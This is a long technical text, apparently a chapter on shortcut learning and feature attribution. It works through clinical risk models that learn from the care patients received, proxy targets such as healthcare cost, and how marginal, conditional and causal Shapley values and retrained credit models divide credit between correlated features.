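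Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, automate the search for the simplest kind of shortcut, a spike at one time step. They average the gradients at each step over all the training examples of a class and flag the class if a single step accounts for more than 15% of the total. This method detected 19 of 24 planted spikes and flagged nothing in models trained on the original data. It would probably miss a seasonal pattern, which spreads over many steps.

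None of the shortcuts in *Right on Time* were seasonal, and the method would need adapting to handle seasonal ones. A model that reads one week of load can't show a yearly cycle in its attributions, because the input is too short to contain one. The season enters through the overall level of the load or through a calendar column, and the developer would have to penalise the column.

Even that could make the predictions worse. In the flu example, a penalty on $S$ would push the model from $15S$ towards $15V$, which fits the training winters equally well. Its prediction for the summer outbreak would go from 0 to 15, but the correct value is 5, so the error would double. Adding a single summer outbreak to the training data would work better, because $10S + 5V$ would then be the only linear model that fits every week.

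## Clinical risk models that read the care a patient received

Hospital records describe what doctors did as well as how ill the patients were. A model trained on them may therefore base its predictions on the care a patient received, which is dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide who should receive care. The standard example comes from the 1990s, when several models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

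### Asthma and pneumonia

A large project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. But another system in the project, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real in the data because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on this pattern might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

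The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed that by, for example, removing the asthma column and retraining, but they had no way to know what else the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, a less accurate linear model. It had learned the same pattern, but people could see the weight for asthma and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is nearly as easy to read and more accurate. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

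$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that training fits to a single feature, and it can have any shape. The $f_{ij}$ terms cover a few pairs of features, ten in this case. The model adds up these values, so a reader can find a patient's age on the age curve and see how much it contributed. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means more risk than average. In a model without pair terms, the height of the curve is also the feature's SHAP score for the log odds, provided the software fills in absent features independently.

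The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, with 46 features. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using readable curves didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison.

The asthma curve has only two points, one for patients with asthma and one for those without. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for editing such models, reports a value of −0.2 for patients with asthma. If a patient's predicted risk of death based on their other features were 10.9%, having asthma would lower it to 9.1%.

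The curves also showed suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. Patients with no result for a common kidney test had a lower risk too, presumably because doctors don't usually order it for people who look healthy. But a curve only describes what the model computes. The explanation for asthma came from people who knew how hospitals treat it, and the explanation for chest pain was still a guess.

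### Editing the curve

Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma curve to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues worked with a physician to set the curve to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the predicted risk. They call the edit conservative, because patients with asthma may really be at higher risk. We can't estimate how much higher from the data, since these patients usually received intensive care and withholding it as an experiment would be unethical.

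The team also edited a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), which made no medical sense. The researchers suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, which delayed some sepsis treatments past the period the model covers. They flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk.

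Test accuracy is a poor way to judge such edits, because the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. Removing a pattern caused by that care can make the model look worse. Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, considers the unedited pneumonia model good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before hospitals use it to decide whom to admit.

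Caruana also advises developers to keep a suspicious feature during training and remove its effect afterwards. If they delete the column first, the model can learn the same effect from correlated features. Without an asthma column, the model might learn that wheezing lowers the risk, and developers would have no asthma curve in which to see the problem.

### Why dropping a feature may change little

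A two-feature model shows how this replacement works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, let $\rho$ be their correlation, and let the target be $y = a x_1 + b x_2$. If we drop $x_1$ and retrain, the best linear model and its mean squared error are

$$\hat y = (b + a\rho)\,x_2, \qquad \text{error} = a^2(1-\rho^2).$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the weight on $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.9 and the error is only 0.19, compared with 1 without the correlation. Shuffling $x_1$ in the original, frozen model would raise the error by 2.

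A drop-and-retrain test therefore measures whether a model can perform well without a column. Even if performance barely falls, the original model may rely heavily on that column, and the new model may still use the pattern the developer wanted to remove. Correlated features also share credit in a single model's attribution scores, but retraining changes the model itself. Dropping several related features together is more informative, as a recent sepsis study illustrates.

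### A sepsis model without its strongest features

Xia and Yang (2026), in *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis*, studied intensive-care patients with pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs). They trained a small neural network on 381 patients and validated it on 161 others. SHAP ranked the SOFA score (a measure of how badly the organs are failing) first, followed by antibiotics and pneumonia.

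This ranking is suspicious because of how the study defined sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, as described in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025), a patient has sepsis if the SOFA score rises by at least 2 points around the time of a suspected infection. In the records, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders both antibiotics and laboratory samples to test for microbes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) adds that a blood culture must follow within 24 hours of the antibiotic. So two of the top three features help define the sepsis label. In the training data, 233 of the 234 patients with sepsis had received antibiotics, compared with 96 of the 147 without.

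For one patient with no antibiotics, no pneumonia and a SOFA score of 0, the model estimated a 0.2% risk of sepsis. But a patient whose infection nobody has noticed yet won't be on antibiotics either, and that would lower the model's risk estimate.

Xia and Yang tested how much the model depended on these features by dropping them and repeating the whole procedure, including the automatic selection of features from a longer list.

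| Features dropped | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, validation patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.837 |
| SOFA score | 0.811 | 0.794 |
| Pneumonia | 0.860 | 0.844 |
| Antibiotics | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| All three | 0.744 | 0.703 |

None of the three features seems essential when removed alone, and the model did slightly better without pneumonia. The three separate changes add up to a drop of 0.075, but removing all three features together lowers performance by 0.134, as we would expect if each can partly replace the others. The validation group is small, and the 95% interval for the full model runs from 0.771 to 0.899, so the single-feature changes could be noise. The result without all three features is below that interval.

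Xia and Yang conclude that the model's performance was not due solely to these features. The test supports this, because the reduced model still did better than guessing, which would score 0.5. But it lost about 40% of the full model's advantage. The longer list also contained platelet count, creatinine and blood pressure, which doctors use to calculate the SOFA score, so the reduced model may still have had access to part of the definition. The researchers' web tool for doctors includes all three dropped features as inputs. A model meant to give an early warning would need to use only information recorded before anyone suspected an infection.

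Treatment features can be legitimate when the model predicts something that happens after the treatment. In *MIMIC-Sepsis*, Huang (2025) found that adding treatment features substantially improved predictions of outcomes such as early death and length of stay for patients who already had sepsis. Such a model could still repeat the asthma mistake if a doctor used it to decide whether to treat.

### Predicting the country from the injury

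Emergency staff who treat someone for self-harm often don't know whether the person has self-harmed before, although earlier self-harm is the strongest predictor of suicide. In *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a patient's record in a European injury database mentions an earlier episode. They used records of 26,554 visits from 15 countries, and 13.7% of the records mentioned one. The model's AUROC on a random test set was 0.800.

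The feature with the highest SHAP score was the value "unspecified" in a field for the risk factor behind the episode, such as a psychiatric condition. Staff record this during the same visit as the patient's history of self-harm, so whether both fields get filled in may depend on how thorough or hurried the clinician was. The researchers also counted records with an unknown history as negatives, and these made up 78% of all negatives, so a model could score well partly by detecting incomplete records.

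When Giustini and colleagues dropped the risk-factor field and retrained, the AUROC fell to 0.765. Eight of the top ten features stayed in the top ten, and the other two were values of the dropped field. This is good evidence that most of the performance doesn't depend on that field, but other fields could still reflect how carefully staff filled in the form.

The researchers learned more by changing the target. When they retrained the model on only the 8,638 records with a known history, "unspecified" dropped out of the top ten, so its high score had apparently come largely from counting unknown histories as negatives. They also trained a version with only the 11 features available when a patient arrives. Its AUROC of 0.762 is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to use the model at triage.

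The researchers had also left the country out of the features, and they tested whether it could be predicted from the others. A second classifier, trained on the same inputs, identified the country correctly for 95.3% of records. They compare this with 6.7% for random guessing among 15 countries, though always guessing Sweden would be right for about a third of the test records. The most useful features were the codes for objects, activities and causes of injury, which countries use differently. Information about the country would help the self-harm model a lot, since 3.0% of Swedish records mention an earlier episode, compared with 41.5% of Spanish ones.

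If a hidden variable can be predicted from the inputs, a model could be using it, but this doesn't show that it does. Giustini and colleagues therefore also tested models on countries that were not in their training data, where the average AUROC was 0.658. A model trained on visits before 2020 and tested on later ones scored 0.674. These drops are consistent with a model that relies on national coding habits, though real differences between patients could also contribute. A developer could investigate further by calculating the AUROC separately within each country in the original test set. Knowing the country can't help a model rank two patients from the same country, so any success in ranking them must come from other information.

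The researchers had earlier dropped the year of the visit for a similar reason. This lowered the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.800 on the random test set but raised it from 0.646 to 0.658 on unseen countries. A developer who looked only at the random test set would have kept the year, though the gain on unseen countries is small compared with the variation between groups of countries.

### When the target is the proxy

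The targets in these studies also depend on care. A patient can't meet the study's definition of sepsis until a doctor orders tests and antibiotics, and an earlier episode of self-harm counts only if someone recorded it. If the target is a poor substitute for what the developer wants to predict, the developer can't detect that from the inputs' attribution scores.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) found such a fault in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45%. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the next year, on the assumption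 that patients with expensive care are the ones who need help.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. They discuss possible causes of the lower spending, including distrust, discrimination, and barriers such as transport and work.

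They describe a fair score $R$ as one that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of interest. With cost as $Y$, the algorithm roughly passed. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With the number of chronic conditions as $Y$, it failed clearly.

SHAP would have correctly explained how each input raised or lowered the predicted cost. High attributions for past spending or serious diagnoses would have looked sensible. Permutation importance uses the true labels, but here those labels were also costs. An intervention test would also have measured only changes in predicted cost. The researchers could find the fault because they had a separate measure of health to compare with the model's scores.

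To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
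| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, though all three could seem reasonable. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

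The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

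A new target should be checked as carefully as the old one. A chronic condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with less access to care may still look healthier in the data than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared measurements that depend less on a doctor's judgement, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score on these measurements too.

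## One fixed model with two correlated features: how credit is divided

The hospital models had dozens of features, and nobody could say exactly how much credit each deserved. The effect of correlation is easier to see in a model with two features and a formula short enough to work out by hand. Even there, the two standard versions of SHAP give different scores, and one of them can assign a large share of the credit to a feature the model never uses.

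### Two sets of scores for one prediction

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ accepts two inputs and ignores the second. For example, $x_1$ could be an applicant's income and $x_2$ their years of education. Both are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$.

Two features have only two possible orders, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

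$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big].$$

The formula for $x_1$ has the same form. Before we know anything about the applicant, the expected output is the average, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Once we know the income, we know the output, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = x_1$. The two versions differ only in $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when we know only the applicant's education.

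Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing income from the background data without regard to education. The average income is 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and

$$\phi_1 = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.$$

Conditional Shapley values fill in incomes that are typical of people with this much education. For jointly normal features, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the standard formula for the average of the absent features given the known ones,

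$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S),$$

where $\mu$ holds the averages and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances. In our case this reduces to $\rho x_2$, so $v(\{2\}) = \rho x_2$ and

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on both features, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The marginal scores are 1 for income and 0 for education, and the conditional scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to 1, the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

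The conditional scores can look odd for less typical people. An applicant with an average income and the same education ($x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$) gets exactly the average output, but the scores are −0.4 for income and 0.4 for education. Knowing the education raises the expected income, and the actual income is lower than that expectation. The average absolute scores over everyone are 0.58 for income and 0.32 for education, so a chart of global importance would make education, which the model doesn't use, look more than half as important as income, the only feature it does use.

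Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for any model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with two features rescaled in this way:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 - \tfrac12\,\rho\,\big(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1\big).$$

The first term is the marginal score, and the second moves credit between the features. If the weights are equal and the case has the same value for both features, the second term is zero, so the two versions can agree even when the features are strongly correlated.

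Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but the method they suggested for estimating it gives marginal values. According to the *shapr* paper (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), nearly all software still computes the marginal version, so a developer who runs a standard package on this model will probably get 1 and 0. Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

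### A protected attribute that is not an input

Now let $x_2$ be a protected attribute, such as sex, that a lender has deliberately left out of the model. We can still score it by treating it as an input that the model ignores. Its marginal Shapley value is then zero for every applicant, however well the other columns predict it. We can infer from this that changing the recorded sex would not change the decision, but not whether the model uses a proxy for sex.

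Conditional values can reveal such a proxy. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal scores were zero. When the researchers included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features received relatively less. They suggest that developers could use the same calculation to detect when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature excluded from its inputs.

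Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* how a developer could hide a model's dependence on sex. If the other features determine a person's sex, the developer can replace the sex column with a formula that calculates it from them. The new model gives the same output for every real person, but its marginal score for sex is zero. They also tried to hide the dependence in a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. After further training with a penalty on using sex, the network's marginal score for sex was zero, but 98.5% of its predictions were unchanged. Its conditional scores were similar before and after. The argument about the formula is more convincing than the 98.5% figure, because sex was still an input to the retrained network, and removing the effect of a minor feature may not change many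 predictions anyway.

A high conditional score doesn't show that anyone built the model to use the attribute, or even that the model contains a proxy in any objectionable sense. If we treat all the real inputs together as $x_1$, then for any model that ignores $x_2$ the formula above reduces to

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_2] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

The attribute's score is half the difference between the average output for people with this attribute and the average for everyone. For example, if the average predicted risk of default is 14% for one group and 10% overall, the attribute gets a score of 2 percentage points for everyone in that group. The score would be the same whether the lender had chosen an input to stand in for the group or the groups differed in how often they had missed payments.

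A developer who only wants to know whether outputs differ between groups can compare the groups' average outputs. Chen and colleagues also point out that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can identify inputs that are proxies for the attribute. Someone then has to judge whether each one is a legitimate basis for the decision.

### Should an unused feature get any credit?

Janzing and colleagues see no reason to adjust the income when the software reveals the education, because setting the education field to a new value inside the computer has no effect on the income field. Their example has two binary features that are always equal and a model that uses only the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each a score of ¼. The flu example had the same equal split, with the virus getting half the credit in a model that used only the season.

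Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain how a feature the model ignores can receive credit even though Shapley's theory guarantees zero for a player who contributes nothing. The guarantee applies to $v$, the expected output for each set of known features, not to the model itself. With conditional filling, education contributes to $v$ because revealing it alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that in a fairness audit, this credit could lead people to believe a model is sensitive to an attribute when it is not.

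They also trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. The model gave non-zero weights to only three of the ten features, but the conditional scores credited the other seven as well. This was partly because their simplest estimate of the conditional average used only patients with exactly the same values. If every measurement of a patient is unique, revealing any one of them identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score whatever the model does. Counting near matches helps, but it's unclear how near they should be. Estimation isn't the only cause, though, because education still gets 0.4 in the income example, where we know the distribution exactly.

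Aas and colleagues take the opposite view and start from the conditional definition. They treat the marginal version as an approximation that assumes independent features and can be badly wrong when the features are correlated. In their real example, a model predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, such as the highest balance in the past year. The two versions gave similar scores to features nearly independent of the rest and very different scores to some correlated ones. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most in the conditional version lowered it most in the marginal version.

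Both sides ran simulations, and each found its own version more accurate. Janzing and colleagues measured errors against $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the marginal score of a linear model, while Aas and colleagues measured them against the exact conditional scores. The experiments show how well the software computes each quantity, but not which quantity a developer should want.

A test by Frye and colleagues is less circular. They generated cases with 20 features that were normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. They trained a detector that identified every outlier, then checked whether those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal values failed this check for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two thirds with more. Conditional values failed far less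 often. Marginal scores are distorted because they are calculated by mixing values from different rows, which creates new outliers.

The correct answer in this test comes from how the researchers made the data, so it doesn't depend on either definition. It explains why a case is unusual, but a developer may instead want to know how the detector responds to each input.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on whether we want to explain the model or the data. As an example of explaining the model, they trained one to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected, because the marginal score in a linear model is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is replaced with its average.

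For the second aim, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model with lasso, which tends to choose a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. But marginal scores also worked better when they switched to elastic net, a training method that spreads the weights over correlated genes. So a researcher who wants to learn about the data can change the model instead of the attribution method.

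Frye and colleagues provide more evidence that conditional scores describe the data. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original model.

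For debugging, it seems to me that a developer who wants to know which inputs a model relies on should start with marginal scores, and that one who suspects a hidden proxy also needs information about correlations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also recommends marginal scores in most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), however, advises against using Shapley values for feature importance except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

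### Children with driving licences

The main drawback of marginal scores is that they depend on how the model treats cases that can't exist. This does no harm in the income example, because the model returns the income regardless of education, but it can matter a lot in a more flexible model. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. A small invented dataset shows how such cases can affect permutation importance.

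Half the people in the data are 12 years old and have no licence, and the other half are 40 and have one. The target is how far they drive in a year, in thousands of kilometres: 0 for the children and 10 for the adults. Two models fit the data perfectly.

| Person | In the data? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 12, no licence | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Age 40, licence | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Age 40, no licence | No | 0 | 0 |
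| Age 12, licence | No | 10 | 30 |

Shuffling the licence column gives licences to half the children and takes them away from half the adults, so each of the four combinations of age and licence makes up a quarter of the rows. Model A is wrong by 10 for children with licences and adults without them, so its mean squared error rises from 0 to 50. Model B is also wrong by 10 for adults without licences, but it is wrong by 30 for children with them, so its error rises to 250. By this measure the licence is five times as important in model B, though the two models agree on everyone in the original data. The extra 200 comes entirely from 12-year-olds with licences, who, unlike adults without licences, could not exist.

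Marginal Shapley values have the same problem. For a 40-year-old with a licence, they assign 5 to the licence and 0 to age in model A, but 10 to the licence and −5 to age in model B. Conditional Shapley values assign 2.5 to each feature in both models.

Whether model B's strange answer matters depends on where the inputs come from. If people sometimes mistype their age, the model may receive a row for a 12-year-old with a licence, and the developer should know that it will predict 30. If the form rejects such entries, the −5 for age is misleading. You can't tell from the score alone which combinations produced it, so it helps to run the model on a few of the mixed rows and look at the outputs.

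### Adding assumptions about direction

Neither the marginal nor the conditional version uses information about cause and effect. Education usually comes before income and affects it, and some researchers want the scores to reflect this.

Asymmetric Shapley values restrict the orders in which features are revealed. If education affects income, only the order that reveals education first counts. Education then gets $v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing) = 0.8$ and income gets the remaining 0.2. Causal Shapley values keep both orders but change how the software fills in absent features. They use the values we would expect if someone had set the known features by intervention, so education changes the expected income only if it is a cause of income.

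The table gives the scores for the same applicant as before, with $\rho = 0.8$ and both features equal to 1.

| Version | Assumption about direction | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | None | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric | Education affects income | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Asymmetric | Income affects education | 1 | 0 |
| Causal | Education affects income | 0.6 | 0.4 |
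| Causal | A third factor affects both | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the two asymmetric rows gives the conditional scores. Rozenfeld shows that this holds for any model with two features and concludes that the conditional version treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other. He considers this a fundamental error, and the marginal version's difficulties with sparse data and impossible cases practical problems that developers can partly fix. His objection is strong if we read 0.4 as the effect of education, but weaker if we read it only as a measure of how informative education is about the output, which is how Frye and colleagues interpret conditional scores.

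van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply asymmetric values to cancer. They study 845 patients with colorectal cancer and predict how long each will live without a relapse. Gene activity often adds little to a prediction that already uses the tumour's stage, which could lead people to conclude that genes don't matter. But genes may affect the outcome partly by affecting the stage. The researchers therefore allow only orders in which the genes come before the stage, so the genes get credit for this indirect effect. In a small simulation, this assumption changed the genetic feature from half as important as another feature to twice as important.

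They argue that asymmetric scores should use conditional filling, since it makes little sense to account for the direction of a relationship while ignoring the relationship itself. In the income example with marginal filling, income adds 1 and education adds 0 in either order, so restricting the orders has no effect.

The scores depend on assuming the right direction. If we got it backwards in the income example, education's score would change from 0.8 to 0 with no change in the model or the data. A developer looking for the inputs a model uses would also find a score of 0 for an unused column more helpful than 0.8.

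### What a developer can do

Reporting both versions is the most informative option. In the income example, a marginal score of 0 and a conditional score of 0.4 for education together show that the model doesn't use the column, but that its output is related to education through something else. A large marginal score with a small conditional score can point to a suppressor. In the earlier example with $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where the model subtracts the noise, the marginal scores were 4 and −3. With normal distributions and the same variances as before (1 for $y$ and 4 for $n$), the conditional scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The model relies heavily on the suppressor, although the suppressor alone gives no information about the output.

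Conditional scores take more work because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Aas and colleagues also consider exact computation impractical for more than about ten features. For linear models with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues found a way to do the slow part of the computation once and reuse the result for every case, but the time needed for that part still grows exponentially with the number of features.

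A second option is to score correlated features as one group. The scores for income and education add up to 1 in every row of the table above, so a single score for the pair avoids having to divide the credit between them. Aas and colleagues did this for the mortgage model, sorting its 28 features into 12 groups based on how strongly each pair was correlated and adding up the scores within each group. Adding up scores doesn't always make the versions agree, though. The two versions still ranked the 12 groups very differently for the customers the researchers examined.

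The software can also reveal all the features in a group together, as in the load forecasting studies. This reduces the number of subsets for the mortgage model from about 268 million to 4,096. A group's score can differ from the sum of its features' individual scores. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when three features are all present, and 0 otherwise, each feature gets ⅓ when scored individually, so two of them add up to ⅔. If those two are grouped, the group gets ½ and the third feature gets ½.

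A group score also changes less if a retrained model shifts its reliance from one member to another. But the developer can't tell from it which member the model uses, and large positive and negative scores within a group can cancel. A group score would be a poor choice for the protected attribute, since a single score for income and sex doesn't separate their effects.

For permutation importance, the developer can shuffle a feature within strata, which are groups of rows with similar values of the correlated features. Shuffling licences only among people of the same age never creates a 12-year-old with a licence. In that dataset, everyone of the same age has the same licence status, so the shuffle changes nothing and the importance of the licence is zero in both models. The zero means that the licence adds no information once we know the age, not that a model ignores it, since Model A relies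 only on the licence.

The income example gives a less extreme result. If the target is income itself, shuffling the whole income column raises the mean squared error by 2. Shuffling it within narrow bands of education raises the error by only $2(1-\rho^2) = 0.72$, because people with the same education have more similar incomes. Education gets zero either way, since this method, unlike conditional Shapley values, never credits a feature the model doesn't use.

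Its main limitation is that it needs a lot of data. Dividing each of five correlated features into four bands makes 1,024 strata, many of which may have only one row or none. Wider bands contain more rows but allow some of the unrealistic combinations again.

Developers who want conditional scores can use Jullum and colleagues' R package, shapr, or its Python version, shaprpy. It offers two ways to estimate $v(S)$. One estimates the distribution of the absent features, draws values from it and averages the model's outputs. The other trains a regression model to predict the output from the known features alone. The package can also compute asymmetric and causal values if the user supplies the causal directions, and it samples subsets when there are too many to run. Improved sampling can match the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% as many subsets.

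For tree-based models, a common alternative is a variant of TreeSHAP that approximates conditional scores from the paths through the trees. Jullum and colleagues warn that this variant is often severely biased. In a simulation by Aas and colleagues with ten skewed, correlated features, TreeSHAP's average error relative to the exact conditional scores was 1.18, the same as that of the standard marginal method. The best of their own methods had an error of 0.20. These errors matter only to someone who wants conditional scores.

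The results from shapr still depend on the chosen method. In Aas and colleagues' tests, a method that assumes normal distributions worked best when the features were normally distributed, but others did better when the data formed two separate clusters. The package includes measures for comparing the methods, and a developer should check whether an important score stays about the same under another method before acting on it.

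## A credit model retrained: when correlated features swap rank

A lender trains a model to predict who will default on a loan, and SHAP ranks income as its most important feature. The lender retrains the model on the same data with a new random seed. Accuracy stays the same, but the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) now ranks first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a proof that no ranking method can fully avoid the problem.

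US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the swap could mean that the same person gets a letter citing low income under one version of the model and high debt under another.

### Flip rates in credit data

In this illustrative example, the two features have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85, and each ranks first in roughly half of 20 retrained models. Caraker and colleagues mostly found lower swap rates when they measured them in credit data.

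Their closest test used 10,000 synthetic applicants whose income, debt ratio, credit score and years in employment all depended on one hidden factor. They trained 25 models and counted how often two features swapped their usual order. The table also includes two real datasets.

| Data | Features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | Income and debt ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
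| Synthetic credit | Credit score and years in employment | 0.92 | 12% |
| Synthetic credit | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |
| German loans | Type of job and owning a telephone | above 0.3 | 40% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Bills from two consecutive months | 0.95 | 16% |

So income and the debt ratio swapped in about 2 of the 25 models, although they are almost copies of each other. The German figure comes from only five models, and neither feature was among the four most important, so few applicants would notice that swap. In a fourth dataset, of 32,581 Lending Club loans, the researchers found three correlated pairs but no instability. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much. Features need to be similarly important as well as correlated to swap rank.

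*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar pattern among 100 retrained models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other 4, while features in the middle of the ranking changed rank between models.

Explanations for individual applicants may be less stable. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% had a different top reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. This figure seems to include applicants for whom only one model gave a different top reason, so a single retraining is probably less likely than that to change an applicant's letter.

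### How one feature gets ahead

All these models were boosted trees, built one small decision tree at a time, with each new tree trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this sequence favours whichever feature the first trees happen to use.

Replacing the trees with simple linear steps shows how the lead arises. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Both predict the target equally well, so small chance differences in the sample decide which one is fitted first. If it is $x_1$, its best weight is 1.8, with 1 for its own contribution and 0.8 for the part of $x_2$ it can predict. The remaining error is $x_2 - 0.8x_1$, and the best weight for $x_2$ is now only 0.36. The model $1.8x_1 + 0.36x_2$ explains 94% of the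 variance. Starting with $x_2$ swaps the weights and gives the same accuracy.

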